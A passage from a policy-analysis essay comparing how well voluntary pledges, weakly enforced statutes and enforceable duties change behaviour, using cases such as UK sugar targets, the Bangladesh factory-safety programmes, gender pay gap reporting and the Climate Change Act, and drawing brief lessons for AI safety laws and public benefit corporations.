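Cafés and restaurants had the same target for milkshakes, but the average sugar content of their milkshakes rose. One possible reason is that the levy applied to packaged drinks, so cafés had less reason to expect that they would ever have to pay it. The café average gives every product equal weight, however popular it is, and the government could not test whether any of these changes were statistically significant.

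The UK government concluded that the results demonstrate what a voluntary programme can achieve, but its examples included drinks subject to the levy, which are evidence for the levy instead. The milk drinks are better evidence for its conclusion, though they suggest that a voluntary target works when a tax is likely to replace it.

### Factory safety in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* puts the toll at more than 1,100 dead and 3,000 injured. Western clothing brands responded with two safety programmes. One was the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and trade unions signed three weeks after the collapse. The other was the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of North American brands and retailers.

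Both programmes inspected factories and required their owners to fix the hazards they found. But the Accord was a contract between the brands and international union federations. Essex Court Chambers (2018) describes it as enforceable through international commercial arbitration, a private process that ends in a binding ruling. The Asser Institute's *International arbitration of business and human rights disputes* lists the brands' duties, which included ensuring enough money for repairs and continuing to buy from factories in the programme. The brands also had to publish inspection reports and stop buying from suppliers that stayed unsafe. The Alliance also described its terms as legally binding, but its member companies ran it, and no union could take a member to arbitration for failing to meet its obligations to suppliers.

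Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this power to bring cases against two fashion brands, which settled. The cases closed in July 2018 after the brands had met the settlement terms, which included paying more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018). Because the brands settled, no tribunal ruled on whether they had broken the agreement. The settlements are still good evidence that enforceability made two companies pay for repairs they had not paid for before the unions brought the cases.

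The completion rates, however, might suggest that it made no difference whether brands signed a binding contract. Factories in the Alliance had completed 93% of repairs, including 90% of those most critical to life safety, according to its final report, as summarised in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, reports that factories under the Accord had fixed 89% of the hazards inspectors found.

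However, completion rates measure what factory owners did, and in both programmes a factory that made too little progress could lose its customers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the Alliance removed 178 factories for this reason. The programmes differed in the consequences for a brand that broke its promises, for instance by leaving a supplier to pay for repairs alone, and completion rates don't measure those consequences.

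Removing factories can also raise the completion rate without any more repairs being made. Suppose that 600 factories stay in a programme and complete 93% of their repairs, while 178 leave after completing half of theirs. If every factory had the same number of repairs to make, the rate would be 93% for the factories that stayed and 83% for all 778. Each programme also ran its own inspections and kept its own counts, so their completion rates may not be comparable.

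The Accord may also have improved the Alliance's results. Some factories supplied brands in both programmes, so repairs that the Accord's inspectors demanded would also have made some of the Alliance's suppliers safer. Anner (2018) says in *Binding Power* that the Accord "set the tone" for inspection and repairs in the industry. Without the Accord, the Alliance might have asked for less, or its members might have faced less criticism for doing less.

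Both programmes also began under intense public attention, which may have changed behaviour more than either set of terms. Brands chose which programme to join, and those willing to risk arbitration may have cared more about safety, or faced more pressure from unions at home, than those that joined the Alliance.

The Bangladeshi comparison is in one respect a better test of enforceability than the Norwegian one. Norway replaced a voluntary target with a statute, which changed both the source of the duty and its enforcement. In Bangladesh, no law required brands to sign the Accord, so both programmes were voluntary, and the main legal difference between them was whether anyone could enforce them. But their voluntary status also limited their reach. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that together they covered about 63% of workers in the country's export garment factories. The rest worked in factories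 that supplied neither group of brands, so even a perfectly enforceable contract would not have protected them.

### Treaties with and without enforcement

The largest body of evidence compares treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and combined results from 82 of them, covering 53 treaties in six fields. Trade and finance treaties generally had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

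Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* then compares the mechanisms used in treaties outside trade and finance. Some had transparency rules, under which members share information. Others had bodies to monitor members or hear complaints, and a few had enforcement mechanisms, which let a court or committee impose a sanction such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. The paper concludes that future treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

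That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because only two of the 33 treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Both were among the five environmental treaties, and the other 28 covered human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters. If those two did well for some other reason, such as having a cheap technical solution to the problem, their success would look like an effect of enforcement.

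The comparison is more balanced in trade and finance, where nine of the 20 treaties had enforcement mechanisms. Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that these treaties worked whether or not they had such a mechanism. GATT was among the best performers, even though a losing government could veto a ruling against it.

Trade treaties still rely on some pressure. If one country raises its tariffs, exporters in other countries lose money and ask their governments to retaliate, which those governments can do without a court. Other governments usually lose nothing when a government tortures its own citizens, so they have little reason to respond. Trade treaties may also succeed because their members wanted lower tariffs anyway, which would fit Downs and colleagues' argument about undemanding treaties.

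Simmons notes that self-selection is a problem in almost all studies of treaties, and that the methods for correcting it are highly imperfect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, but it is hard to see how signing it could have caused either. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and expect few consequences for breaking them. Almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers also have very few non-members to compare with members.

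The timing of treaties' effects is also hard to interpret. In his summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders), the lead researcher says that studies found much smaller effects at ratification than at signing, and none when treaties came into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties change behaviour more through negotiation and social pressure than through law. It could equally mean that governments sign around the time they change their policies anyway, as von Stein argued about the IMF's Article VIII.

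The method also limits what the averages can show. Hoffman and colleagues combined studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A treaty that cuts pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.2, scores 5. One that cuts it by 10%, with a standard error of 4, scores only 2.5. A low score may therefore mean that a treaty had little effect or that researchers had too little data to measure its effect well.

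### When non-binding rules did as well

Rules that no court would enforce worked well for British boards, packaged milk drinks, the Alliance's factories and trade treaties without enforcement clauses. In each case, somebody other than a court could penalise a breach. Investors could criticise a board, the Treasury could extend a tax, brands could drop a factory and governments could raise tariffs. These penalties also fell on the party that had failed, whereas the threat to Norwegian companies applied to all of them, however each behaved.

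The parties could also comply without giving up much. A company can appoint a woman to its board and still fill every seat, and a milk drink can contain less sugar without becoming a different product. But cutting a fifth of the sugar from chocolate changes the product, and a company that does it alone may lose customers to one that does not. Sugar in chocolate hardly changed, even though the British government published results for named manufacturers and retailers.

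Outsiders could also check the results by counting directors or measuring sugar in a laboratory. But measurement, like publicity, was not enough. Norway's statistics office counted directors throughout the voluntary period, and most companies still missed the target.

Related binding rules may also have made the non-binding ones more effective. British companies had seen Norway impose a quota, milk-drink makers had seen the levy imposed on soft drinks, and the Alliance worked in the same country and industry as the Accord. If the binding rules did help, a simple comparison understates what enforceability achieved, and the same voluntary targets might do worse in a field with no binding rules.

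## Laws on companies that carry no working penalty

The binding rules in the last section carried consequences, such as the dissolution of a Norwegian company or a tax on every litre of drink. A legislature can also impose a duty, on companies or on the government itself, with about as little enforcement as a pledge. Firms that still obey may do so because the duty is law or because of features that came with it, such as a deadline. Two British reporting duties help to separate these explanations, because neither has led to fines but companies have obeyed one much more than the other.

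### Modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of what they are doing about slavery in their operations and supply chains. *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act Reporting*, a study of farming companies, lists the formalities: the board must approve the statement, a director must sign it and the company's homepage must link to it. A business that has done nothing can comply by saying so, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out in *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?*

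A minister can ask the High Court to order a company to publish its modern slavery statement. According to UNODC's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, a company that defied the order could face an unlimited fine. But the government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, that it had never used the power. The law firm Linklaters also wrote in its *ESG quick guide* that it did not know of it being used.

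The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act* (2021) counted 16,000 statements over five years and estimated that about 60% of the companies covered had complied. Few of those companies would have written a board-approved statement unprompted, so the Act probably caused most of them. It is much less clear that the Act changed anything in the supply chains.

The statements are often poor. The *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part, blamed weak enforcement and confusion about what companies had to report. Osborne Clarke cites government data in which just over half of businesses included goals in their statements in 2024–25, down from over three-quarters in 2023. Goals are a rough measure of quality, since a company can set easy ones, but the fall is a bad sign for a law meant to encourage companies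 to compete on their efforts against slavery.

### Gender pay gap reports

Britain first tried to get employers to publish their gender pay gaps voluntarily. In 2011 the government started a scheme called Think, Act, Report, and more than 300 organisations signed up. The government knew of only about 11 that had published pay gap information, according to the Department for Education's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2017). The government's page on *Think, Act, Report* told signatories that they did not have to publish pay data, so those that didn't publish broke no promise. IFF Research's *Company Reporting* gives a better baseline. In this 2014 survey of 855 employers with at least 150 staff, 2% had reported the findings of a pay gap review outside the organisation.

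Regulations made in 2017 require employers with at least 250 staff to publish their gender pay gap figures every year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the regulator responsible for the duty, reports in *Formal investigations lead to 100% compliance on gender pay gap reporting* that about 10,500 organisations did so for 2019.

The regulations themselves set no fine. Parliament had given ministers the power to make non-reporting an offence, but they relied on the EHRC's general powers instead. Linklaters' *Gender pay gap* explains why those powers may not apply. They cover breaches of the Equality Act 2010 itself, whereas the duty to publish is in regulations made under that Act. The EHRC raised this problem in 2016, then said in 2018 that it had the powers it needed. No employer seems to have thought the question worth taking to court.

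From the 2023 to the 2025 deadlines, the EHRC sent 1,886 warning notices but opened no investigations, obtained no court orders and imposed no fines, according to data that a law firm obtained for Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026). It sent 625 of those notices in 2025, equal to about 6% of the number of employers that normally report. By September only ten employers had still not reported, and the EHRC named them publicly. In November it announced in its *Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25* (2025) that all ten had either reported or turned out not to be covered.

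The duty is therefore only partly unenforced. The EHRC can identify most late employers from the register, and it has occasionally done more than send a letter. In 2019 it opened formal investigations into six organisations, which then reported and signed legal agreements to report on time for the next five years. In the earlier decision rule, d (the chance of detection) is close to one and e (the chance of a penalty) is close to zero. Complying also costs little. The government estimated the cost at £3.8 million a year across 7,960 employers, or about £480 each, so even a small worry about bad publicity or legal trouble would be enough to make an employer report.

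Reporting is nearly complete, but some figures may be wrong. The EHRC questioned the accuracy of only 42 employers' data in 2025. It looks for signs such as statistically impossible combinations of figures, so a plausible but false figure would probably escape notice.

### When the regulator stepped back

In March 2020, ten days before the deadline for gender pay gap reports, the government suspended enforcement because of the pandemic and said it no longer expected employers to report. More than 3,000 had already done so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting cancelled due to coronavirus*. Personnel Today, a magazine for human resources managers, gives a final total of 6,154, against 10,841 the year before. About 3,000 employers therefore reported after the suspension, though many had probably finished the calculations already.

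The following year is a better test of enforcement because the legal deadline stayed in early April 2021. CMS's *Six month suspension to the enforcement of gender pay gap reporting* describes how the EHRC encouraged employers to meet the deadline if they could but promised to take no action before 5 October. Only about 2,475 organisations had reported by the April deadline. By October, 9,620 had reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting*.

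Most employers therefore treated the regulator's date as the real deadline. Their delay is evidence that a statutory deadline alone is not enough to make employers comply on time. The difference in October was that the EHRC might start chasing them, although it rarely went beyond a warning. The delay does not show that they would have ignored the law indefinitely, since some were short of staff because of the pandemic and many probably understood the EHRC's announcement as permission to wait.

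### Whether publication changed pay

The regulations require employers to publish their pay gaps but not to reduce them. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, tested whether publication reduced the gaps. They compared firms just above the 250-employee threshold with firms just below it, before and after the first reporting deadline in 2018. They classified firms by their size in 2015, before the government announced the threshold, so a firm could not affect the comparison by shrinking to avoid the law.

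In firms that had to report, the gap between men's and women's hourly pay narrowed by about 3 percentage points, or about 19% of the original 16% gap. It narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, ending up 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been. The law had no detectable effect on women's pay.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Pay transparency and gender equality*, an earlier working paper by Duchini, Simion and Turrell, estimated it at 14%. In the later study, the effect on the gap was no longer statistically significant when Blundell and colleagues included firms up to 100 employees from the threshold, or classified firms by their 2014 size. Their main estimate follows people who stayed with the same employer. When they allowed for people joining and leaving, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. The slowdown in men's pay was less sensitive to the range of firm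 sizes and the year used to classify firms.

Another study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021), concluded that the law had little effect. Between the first and second years of reporting, the gap narrowed only in firms with 250 to 499 employees, and by only 0.41 percentage points. However, the second year's figures described pay on 5 April 2018, one day after the first deadline for private employers. Firms had hardly any time to react to the publicity, so this result does not rule out the later effect that Blundell and colleagues found.

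If the effect is real, publicity is a likely cause. Blundell and colleagues found that firms with a gap one standard deviation larger ranked 9 or 10 places lower, out of 1,342, in surveys of how women and workers saw each brand. Firms that spent more on advertising also seemed to narrow their gaps more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why companies obeyed one duty more than the other

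| | Modern slavery statement | Gender pay gap report |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The company's own account of its steps, if any | Prescribed figures on pay and bonuses |
| Deadline | Depends on the company's financial year | Same date each year for all private employers |
| Place | Company website; government register is optional | Company website and government register |
| Response to lateness | A minister may go to court but has not | The EHRC sends a warning |
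| Share reporting | About 60% in 2021 | Nearly 100% |

Pay figures are easier to produce than an account of a supply chain. In IFF Research's survey, 99% of employers already kept payroll and staff records on computers, whereas a retailer may know little about the factories that supply its suppliers. But this difficulty can't explain why 40% of companies failed to comply with section 54, because a company that knows nothing about its suppliers can comply by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps.

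Publishing that statement might embarrass a company more than publishing nothing, because journalists can quote an admission that it does nothing about slavery but may never notice its silence. The government had no register for the Act's first years, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) describes the Centre's own register as the only public collection of statements. By contrast, the regulator can see within days that a pay gap report is missing. Out-Law's *EHRC to begin gender pay gap investigations in June* reports that in the first year the EHRC began writing to late employers on 9 April, five days after the deadline, and that more than 400 of them soon reported or said they were not covered.

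The prescribed figures also matter because they let a reader rank two employers by their median pay gaps, whereas the same reader would struggle to rank two descriptions of an anti-slavery policy. An AI safety law that let each developer describe its precautions in its own words would have the same weakness as section 54, even if every developer complied.

These features were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The 2021 delay suggests the regulator's attention mattered, because the required figures and the public register did not change that year.

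### Public benefit corporations

Several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have organized as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose founding documents name at least one benefit to people other than shareholders. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

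Plaintiffs can sue to enforce this balance only if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares are listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of them or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An earlier version, Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), said only that shareholders above the threshold could bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf. The current wording bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any kind of action to enforce the balance.

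For an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the 2% of shares needed to sue would be worth about $2 billion. Listing the company would cut the threshold to $2 million, which many more investors could meet. People harmed by the company's products still could not sue to enforce this duty unless they owned enough shares, because directors do not owe it to them under the statute.

A shareholder who can sue will also find it hard to win. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board with no conflicts of interest reads its safety team's warnings and releases a model anyway, the shareholder has to show that no sensible person would have agreed to the release. Owning stock that will rise in value after the release does not by itself count as a conflict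 under this duty.

The same test protects a board that gives up revenue by withholding a model. This may be the form's main practical value, since directors who want to put safety first can cite a statute when shareholders complain. The statute does little to deter directors who want to release the model.

The reporting duty is weaker than either British duty. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit and how well it has met them. The company chooses how to measure success, and it need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its founding document or bylaws require it.

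Founders who care about the public benefit are more likely to choose this legal form, so it is hard to show that the form itself changes decisions. Board records showing that directors gave up profit and cited the balancing duty as a reason would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

### What a statute adds without a penalty

A statute can survive a period without enforcement. The pay gap reporting regulations stayed in force when the government suspended reporting in 2020, so it did not have to persuade thousands of employers to sign up again afterwards.

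A statute can also set one standard for every company it covers, including those that would never have volunteered. Fewer than 600 firms below the 250-employee threshold publish pay gap figures each year, under 0.1% of active firms of that size according to Blundell and colleagues. Most firms below the threshold are far smaller than the ones the law covers, so the comparison exaggerates the law's effect, but it suggests that few of the 10,500 would have reported without a duty. Section 54 also applies to companies whether or not they are careful, but it does not prescribe what their statements must contain, so outsiders have much less to compare.

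Later governments can build on a duty that already exists. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, employers that report pay gaps will also have to publish plans for reducing them. Mondaq's *ERA 2025 Commencement Regulations, Equality Action Plans, Pay Gap Reporting* expects this to become compulsory for 2027–28, after a voluntary year. Legislators could similarly add to the duties in AI laws such as California's SB 53, but they may not do so. The British government said in its parliamentary answer that it had committed to strengthening the Modern Slavery Act, but Osborne Clarke, writing after the 2024–25 figures came out, still describes the Act as having no specific penalties.

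## Duties on public bodies that courts cannot effectively enforce

Legislatures impose weakly enforced duties on governments as well as on companies. In 2000, for example, the British Parliament required ministers to adopt a strategy against fuel poverty, which is when people cannot afford to heat their homes. The environmental group Friends of the Earth later took ministers to court over this duty. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held that ministers had to write a strategy and make reasonable efforts to meet its target, but that courts could not hold them to account for missing the target.

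### Why courts hold back

Reid's *A New Sort of Duty?* (2012) classifies the duties that British statutes place on public bodies. Five of his types appear below, with examples from environmental law.

| Duty | Example | What a court would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a task | Produce a land use strategy | Whether the strategy exists |
| Follow a procedure | Consult people before publishing it | Whether the consultation happened |
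| Have regard to something | Consider the desirability of conserving nature | Whether officials considered it |
| Make an effort | Make government buildings energy-efficient "so far as reasonably practicable" | Whether the effort was reasonable |
| Achieve an outcome | Cut net UK emissions by at least 80% by 2050 | Whether emissions fell far enough |

Courts are reluctant to enforce a duty that sets a broad aim. English judges call this a target duty, meaning that a public body should work towards the aim but no individual has a right to the result. Education authorities, for instance, had a duty to provide "sufficient" schools, but a child without a school place could not use it to demand one. In *Regina (A) v Lambeth London Borough Council* (2001), the Court of Appeal took the same view of councils' duty to look after the welfare of children in their area. That duty did not become enforceable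 for a particular child even after the council had assessed the child's needs.

In a health-service case summarised by the law reporter ICLR, the Court of Appeal treated a health body's duty as a target because the body might have failed to meet it through no fault of its own, and because it owed the duty to the whole population.

A duty to achieve a precise outcome is also hard to enforce if no court order could bring that outcome about. A court could not find that the government had missed a 2050 emissions target until the figures were published after 2050, and its declaration would only repeat what they showed. To do anything useful sooner, judges would have to choose between policies and decide how ministers should spend public money. In the fuel poverty case, the Court of Appeal said it would be "constitutionally startling" for a court to set the government's spending priorities.

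Standing, the right to bring a case, used to be a bigger obstacle, but English courts have relaxed their rules considerably. Compensation is still unlikely, because hardly anyone could show what they personally lost when the country missed its target.

American courts have similar limits. The Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, had a statutory duty to keep certain wild areas suitable for protection as wilderness. An environmental group sued because the Bureau was allowing off-road vehicles there. The group lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific, discrete action. The Bureau had to protect the land, but it could decide how. If Congress had told the Bureau to close a particular track by a particular date, a court could have ordered the closure.

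The group also relied on the Bureau's own land use plan, but the Court treated the plan as a series of guidelines rather than a legally binding commitment, according to ELR's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An agency's written promise may therefore be no easier to enforce than a general duty in a statute.

Courts do sometimes enforce outcomes. When water at some British bathing sites failed EU standards, the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice, which found it in breach and refused to accept its circumstances as an excuse. That court was judging a member state from outside, so British courts' reluctance to enforce outcomes depends partly on what they think judges should decide for their own government.

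Reid suggests several reasons for putting a target into law even if no court will enforce it. Ministers get credit for appearing to act, officials who want money for the target can argue that it is the law, and later governments will find a statute harder to abandon than a policy. Lord Rooker told the House of Lords that the climate bill was about "trying to change institutional behaviour through a change in the law".

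### Carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 originally required ministers to ensure that net UK greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 were at least 80% below their 1990 level. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to 100%, usually called net zero. Few of the ministers who make climate policy now will still be in office in 2050, so the Act also sets duties with much earlier deadlines.

*10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) describes how the Act's carbon budgets work. Each budget caps the country's total emissions over five years. The Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, recommends the budget, and Parliament passes it into law about 12 years before it starts. Ministers must then prepare policies to meet it. The committee reports to Parliament by the end of June each year on whether the country is on track, and ministers must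 reply by 15 October. Ministers can reject the committee's advice but must explain why. The Act sets no penalty for missing a budget.

Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 people, including ministers, civil servants, MPs and business representatives. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), the journal version of the study, reports that most respondents said the Act had changed how the government dealt with climate change. They disagreed about whether it gave enough protection against backsliding.

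The most persuasive examples come from times when powerful people disliked the policy. In 2011 the Treasury led opposition within the government to the fourth carbon budget, but Parliament passed it anyway. The opponents won only a later review, which left the budget unchanged. In 2012 Owen Paterson, a climate sceptic, became environment secretary while his department was preparing its first national plan for adapting to climate change. One of his civil servants recalled that Paterson's reluctance created "a lot more work", but the law required the plan, so the department had to find staff for it. The plan was published in 2013.

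Deadlines seem to have helped. Governments of different parties kept to the Act's formal requirements, including the yearly exchange with the committee. But the Act sets no fixed deadline for publishing a plan to meet a new budget, and ministers took 15 months to publish one after Parliament passed the fifth budget in 2016.

A government can meet all these requirements without doing much about emissions. One interviewee said ministers had supported the Act but "got rid of almost all the policies designed to implement it". Year after year, the committee pointed out the gap between targets and policies, and ministers replied without closing it. Dudley (2024), in a doctoral thesis on 700 of the committee's recommendations, notes that very little is known about how much such bodies influence policy.

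Interviews are also weak evidence of what would have happened without the Act. Many of the respondents had worked on climate policy, and Fankhauser, as the study discloses, is a former member of the committee they were praising. LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024) gives a broadly favourable account of similar laws in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, but it too relies heavily on interviews with 73 experts.

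Britain met its first two carbon budgets, covering 2008 to 2017, "with relative ease", perhaps because they demanded little, like the treaties that Downs and colleagues described. Emissions were already falling before the Act, partly because power stations had switched from coal to gas and heavy industry had shrunk, and the financial crisis then reduced them further.

The Act's supporters have a better case in electricity. Low-carbon sources supplied 20% of Britain's power in 2008 and 45% in 2016. Interviewees agreed that the Act was a major reason but disagreed about how much credit the EU's renewable energy targets deserved.

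Cleaner electricity did not directly help Britain meet its budgets. Power stations were part of the EU's emissions trading system, in which firms buy and sell permits to emit. For firms in that system, the budgets counted Britain's allocation of permits rather than the firms' actual emissions. If Britain had permits for 200 million tonnes and these firms emitted only 150 million, the budget still counted 200 million. Fankhauser and colleagues credit the change in the power sector with helping to meet the first two budgets, but this seems inconsistent with the accounting rules they describe. The Act may have changed the power sector substantially, but meeting the budgets is not evidence that it did.

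### What the courts enforced

In 2018 it was unclear whether a court would enforce the Climate Change Act against a reluctant government. In 2022, Friends of the Earth, two other campaign groups and an individual challenged the government's strategy for reaching net zero. The High Court found that the government had breached sections 13 and 14 of the Act, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government Net Zero Strategy in breach of Climate Change Act*. Those sections require ministers to prepare policies for meeting the carbon budgets and to report them to Parliament. The minister had not received the information needed to approve the strategy lawfully.

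Friends of the Earth's (2022) briefing on the case quotes the judge's remark that parliamentary accountability is "no less fundamental to our constitution" than parliamentary sovereignty. Parliament needs to know what a plan will achieve in order to hold ministers to account for it. The court ordered a new report by 31 March 2023, and the government dropped its appeal, according to Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State for Business*. A 2024 ruling again enforced the planning duties but not the target itself.

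These rulings are consistent with the distinction in *Norton*. The Act required ministers to take a specific step, so the court could order them to take it properly. It did not tell them which policies to choose. A better plan might still reduce emissions, because ministers would find it harder to hide policies that fall short. But they could publish an honest plan and fail to carry it out.

### Future generations in Wales

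The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 gives a court much less to enforce. It requires public bodies to pursue sustainable development and lists seven broad goals, including "attractive, viable, safe and well-connected communities". A Future Generations Commissioner promotes the interests of future residents of Wales.

Parents tried to use the Act against a council that had decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive, arguing that the closure would harm their community. The High Court dismissed their case in March 2019. According to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, the judge said the Act could not trigger a judicial review because it prescribed only a high-level duty. The parents could point to a goal that the closure might damage, but not to a specific step the council had failed to take.

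The Act's supporters can cite the M4 relief road, a 14-mile motorway that the Welsh Government had planned to build around Newport. The Commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the road did not fit the Act. *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reports that the government told the public inquiry her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted". But in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed this as a "brave decision" and said the road had not reflected the Act's ambitions.

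Drakeford gave the Act little credit when explaining his decision. His letter, quoted in Highways Magazine's *M4 relief road plans dropped*, says the Cabinet would not fund the road because of its cost and uncertainty about the government's finances. He also gave "very significant weight" to environmental damage on the Gwent Levels (quoted in AOL's *M4 relief road plans axed*, 2019). The damage would have affected sites of special scientific interest, which public bodies already had a separate legal duty to protect.

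In a speech on the day of the decision, reproduced by University College Cork, Drakeford also rejected the idea that a project must satisfy all seven goals equally. He thought ministers would inevitably have to balance them. That is a reasonable reading of such broad goals, but it lets ministers defend almost any project by describing the balance they struck. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reports that Howe then arranged to meet the government to discuss their fundamental differences over the law.

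Howe's objections may still have made the road harder to approve, and without the Act there would have been no Commissioner to make them. But the cost alone was enough for the Cabinet to refuse funding, so the case is poor evidence that the Act changed the outcome.

### Child poverty

The Child Poverty Act 2010 required ministers to ensure that by 2020 fewer than 10% of children lived in households with less than 60% of the median income. It also set up an independent commission and required reports to Parliament, much as the Climate Change Act had done.

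The Labour government that introduced the Act had set itself an earlier target of halving child poverty by 2010. It missed this target, as the next UK Government pointed out. This broke no legal duty, because the Act made only the 2020 target binding and required only a report on the 2010 figures.

According to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, the poverty rate fell from 27% in 1996–97 to 17% in 2013–14, an average of about 0.6 percentage points a year. To reach 10% by 2020–21, it would have had to fall by one percentage point a year. But the BMJ's *Government abolishes child poverty target* reports that the number of children below the poverty line had stayed at about 2.3 million between 2011–12 and 2013–14.

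In 2015, before it had missed the target, the government announced that it would abolish it, calling the income measure "deeply flawed and a poor test". This complaint had some basis, because the poverty line moves with the median income. If the median is £500 a week, the line is £300. If a recession lowers the median to £480, the line falls to £288, and a family living on £290 is now above it without being any better off. But many countries use the same measure, and the government could have proposed a better target instead.

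The *Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016* repealed the child poverty targets and the duty to meet them. Parliament also renamed what was left of the 2010 law the *Life Chances Act 2010*, but its opening line still describes it as "An Act to set targets relating to the eradication of child poverty".

Ministers had reduced their efforts before the repeal. Lister, a member of the House of Lords, cites a parliamentary answer showing that the government's Child Poverty Unit fell from the equivalent of 23.3 full-time staff in 2012–13 to 10.5 in 2015–16. The duty was still in force, but a court would probably have thought it too early to hear a case about a target for 2020.

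Another outcome duty, in the Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010, ended even sooner. The Act required the Treasury to halve public borrowing, as a share of national income, within four years, and expressly ruled out enforcement by the courts. The next government repealed it, set no legally binding target in its place, and created a watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, to report on the public finances. A government with a majority in Parliament can usually repeal a duty it finds inconvenient, so a duty it places on itself is in this respect more like a voluntary pledge.

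### Organisations that defend a duty

The climate target also created costs that ministers disliked, yet Parliament made it stricter, perhaps partly because climate law had well-organised defenders. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate bill collected about 130,000 signatures, and the group later went to court when it thought ministers had broken the resulting Act.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested a similar idea with six political rights in constitutions around the world. They distinguished individual rights from organisational rights, such as the rights to form trade unions and political parties. A single critic may have little money or influence with which to resist a government that silences them, whereas unions facing restrictions already have members, funds and a strong reason to fight back.

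Chilton and Versteeg used a method intended to reduce self-selection bias. Their main finding, according to the review essay *Empirical constitutional studies*, was that organisational rights made a tangible difference to what governments did, but individual rights did not. The method may not remove the bias completely. For example, powerful unions may lead a country both to write union rights into its constitution and to respect them.

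Organisations can sometimes defend a right without help from an independent court. In a post about this research, Summary, Judgment notes that governments often want people to think they follow their own constitutions, so they find it hard to ignore an organisation that publicises a violation. The Climate Change Committee can put similar pressure on ministers because it publishes its own assessment every year, which they must answer.

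But people trying to hold a public body to its duty need something specific to demand. Wales had a Commissioner who was willing to criticise the government, and the parents at Cymer Afan had lawyers, but under the Well-being of Future Generations Act both could argue only about broad goals. The Climate Change Act set specific requirements for preparing and reporting policies, so Friends of the Earth could show that ministers had not met them.

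The specific steps a duty requires must also be close to the result Parliament wants. The Climate Change Act's adaptation duties required regular risk assessments and plans, and the same committee monitored them. Governments produced the documents, but interviewees struggled to name any concrete protection against climate change that had resulted. One pointed out that the Act did not require the risks themselves to fall.

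The duties that governments kept most reliably required a specific step that ministers could take themselves, preferably by a fixed date, with an independent body or campaign group ready to object if they did not. Governments have been less reliable in keeping duties to achieve a wider result. The child poverty target was as measurable as the carbon budgets and was monitored by a commission, but this did not prevent its repeal. Cost may explain some of the difference, since governments reduce child poverty largely by paying families more from public funds, while energy customers paid for much of the change in the power sector. The early carbon budgets also required little from the ministers in office at the time. If later budgets require unpopular changes to heating, transport and farming, a government may be more tempted to repeal them.

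## Where public agencies and private firms differ

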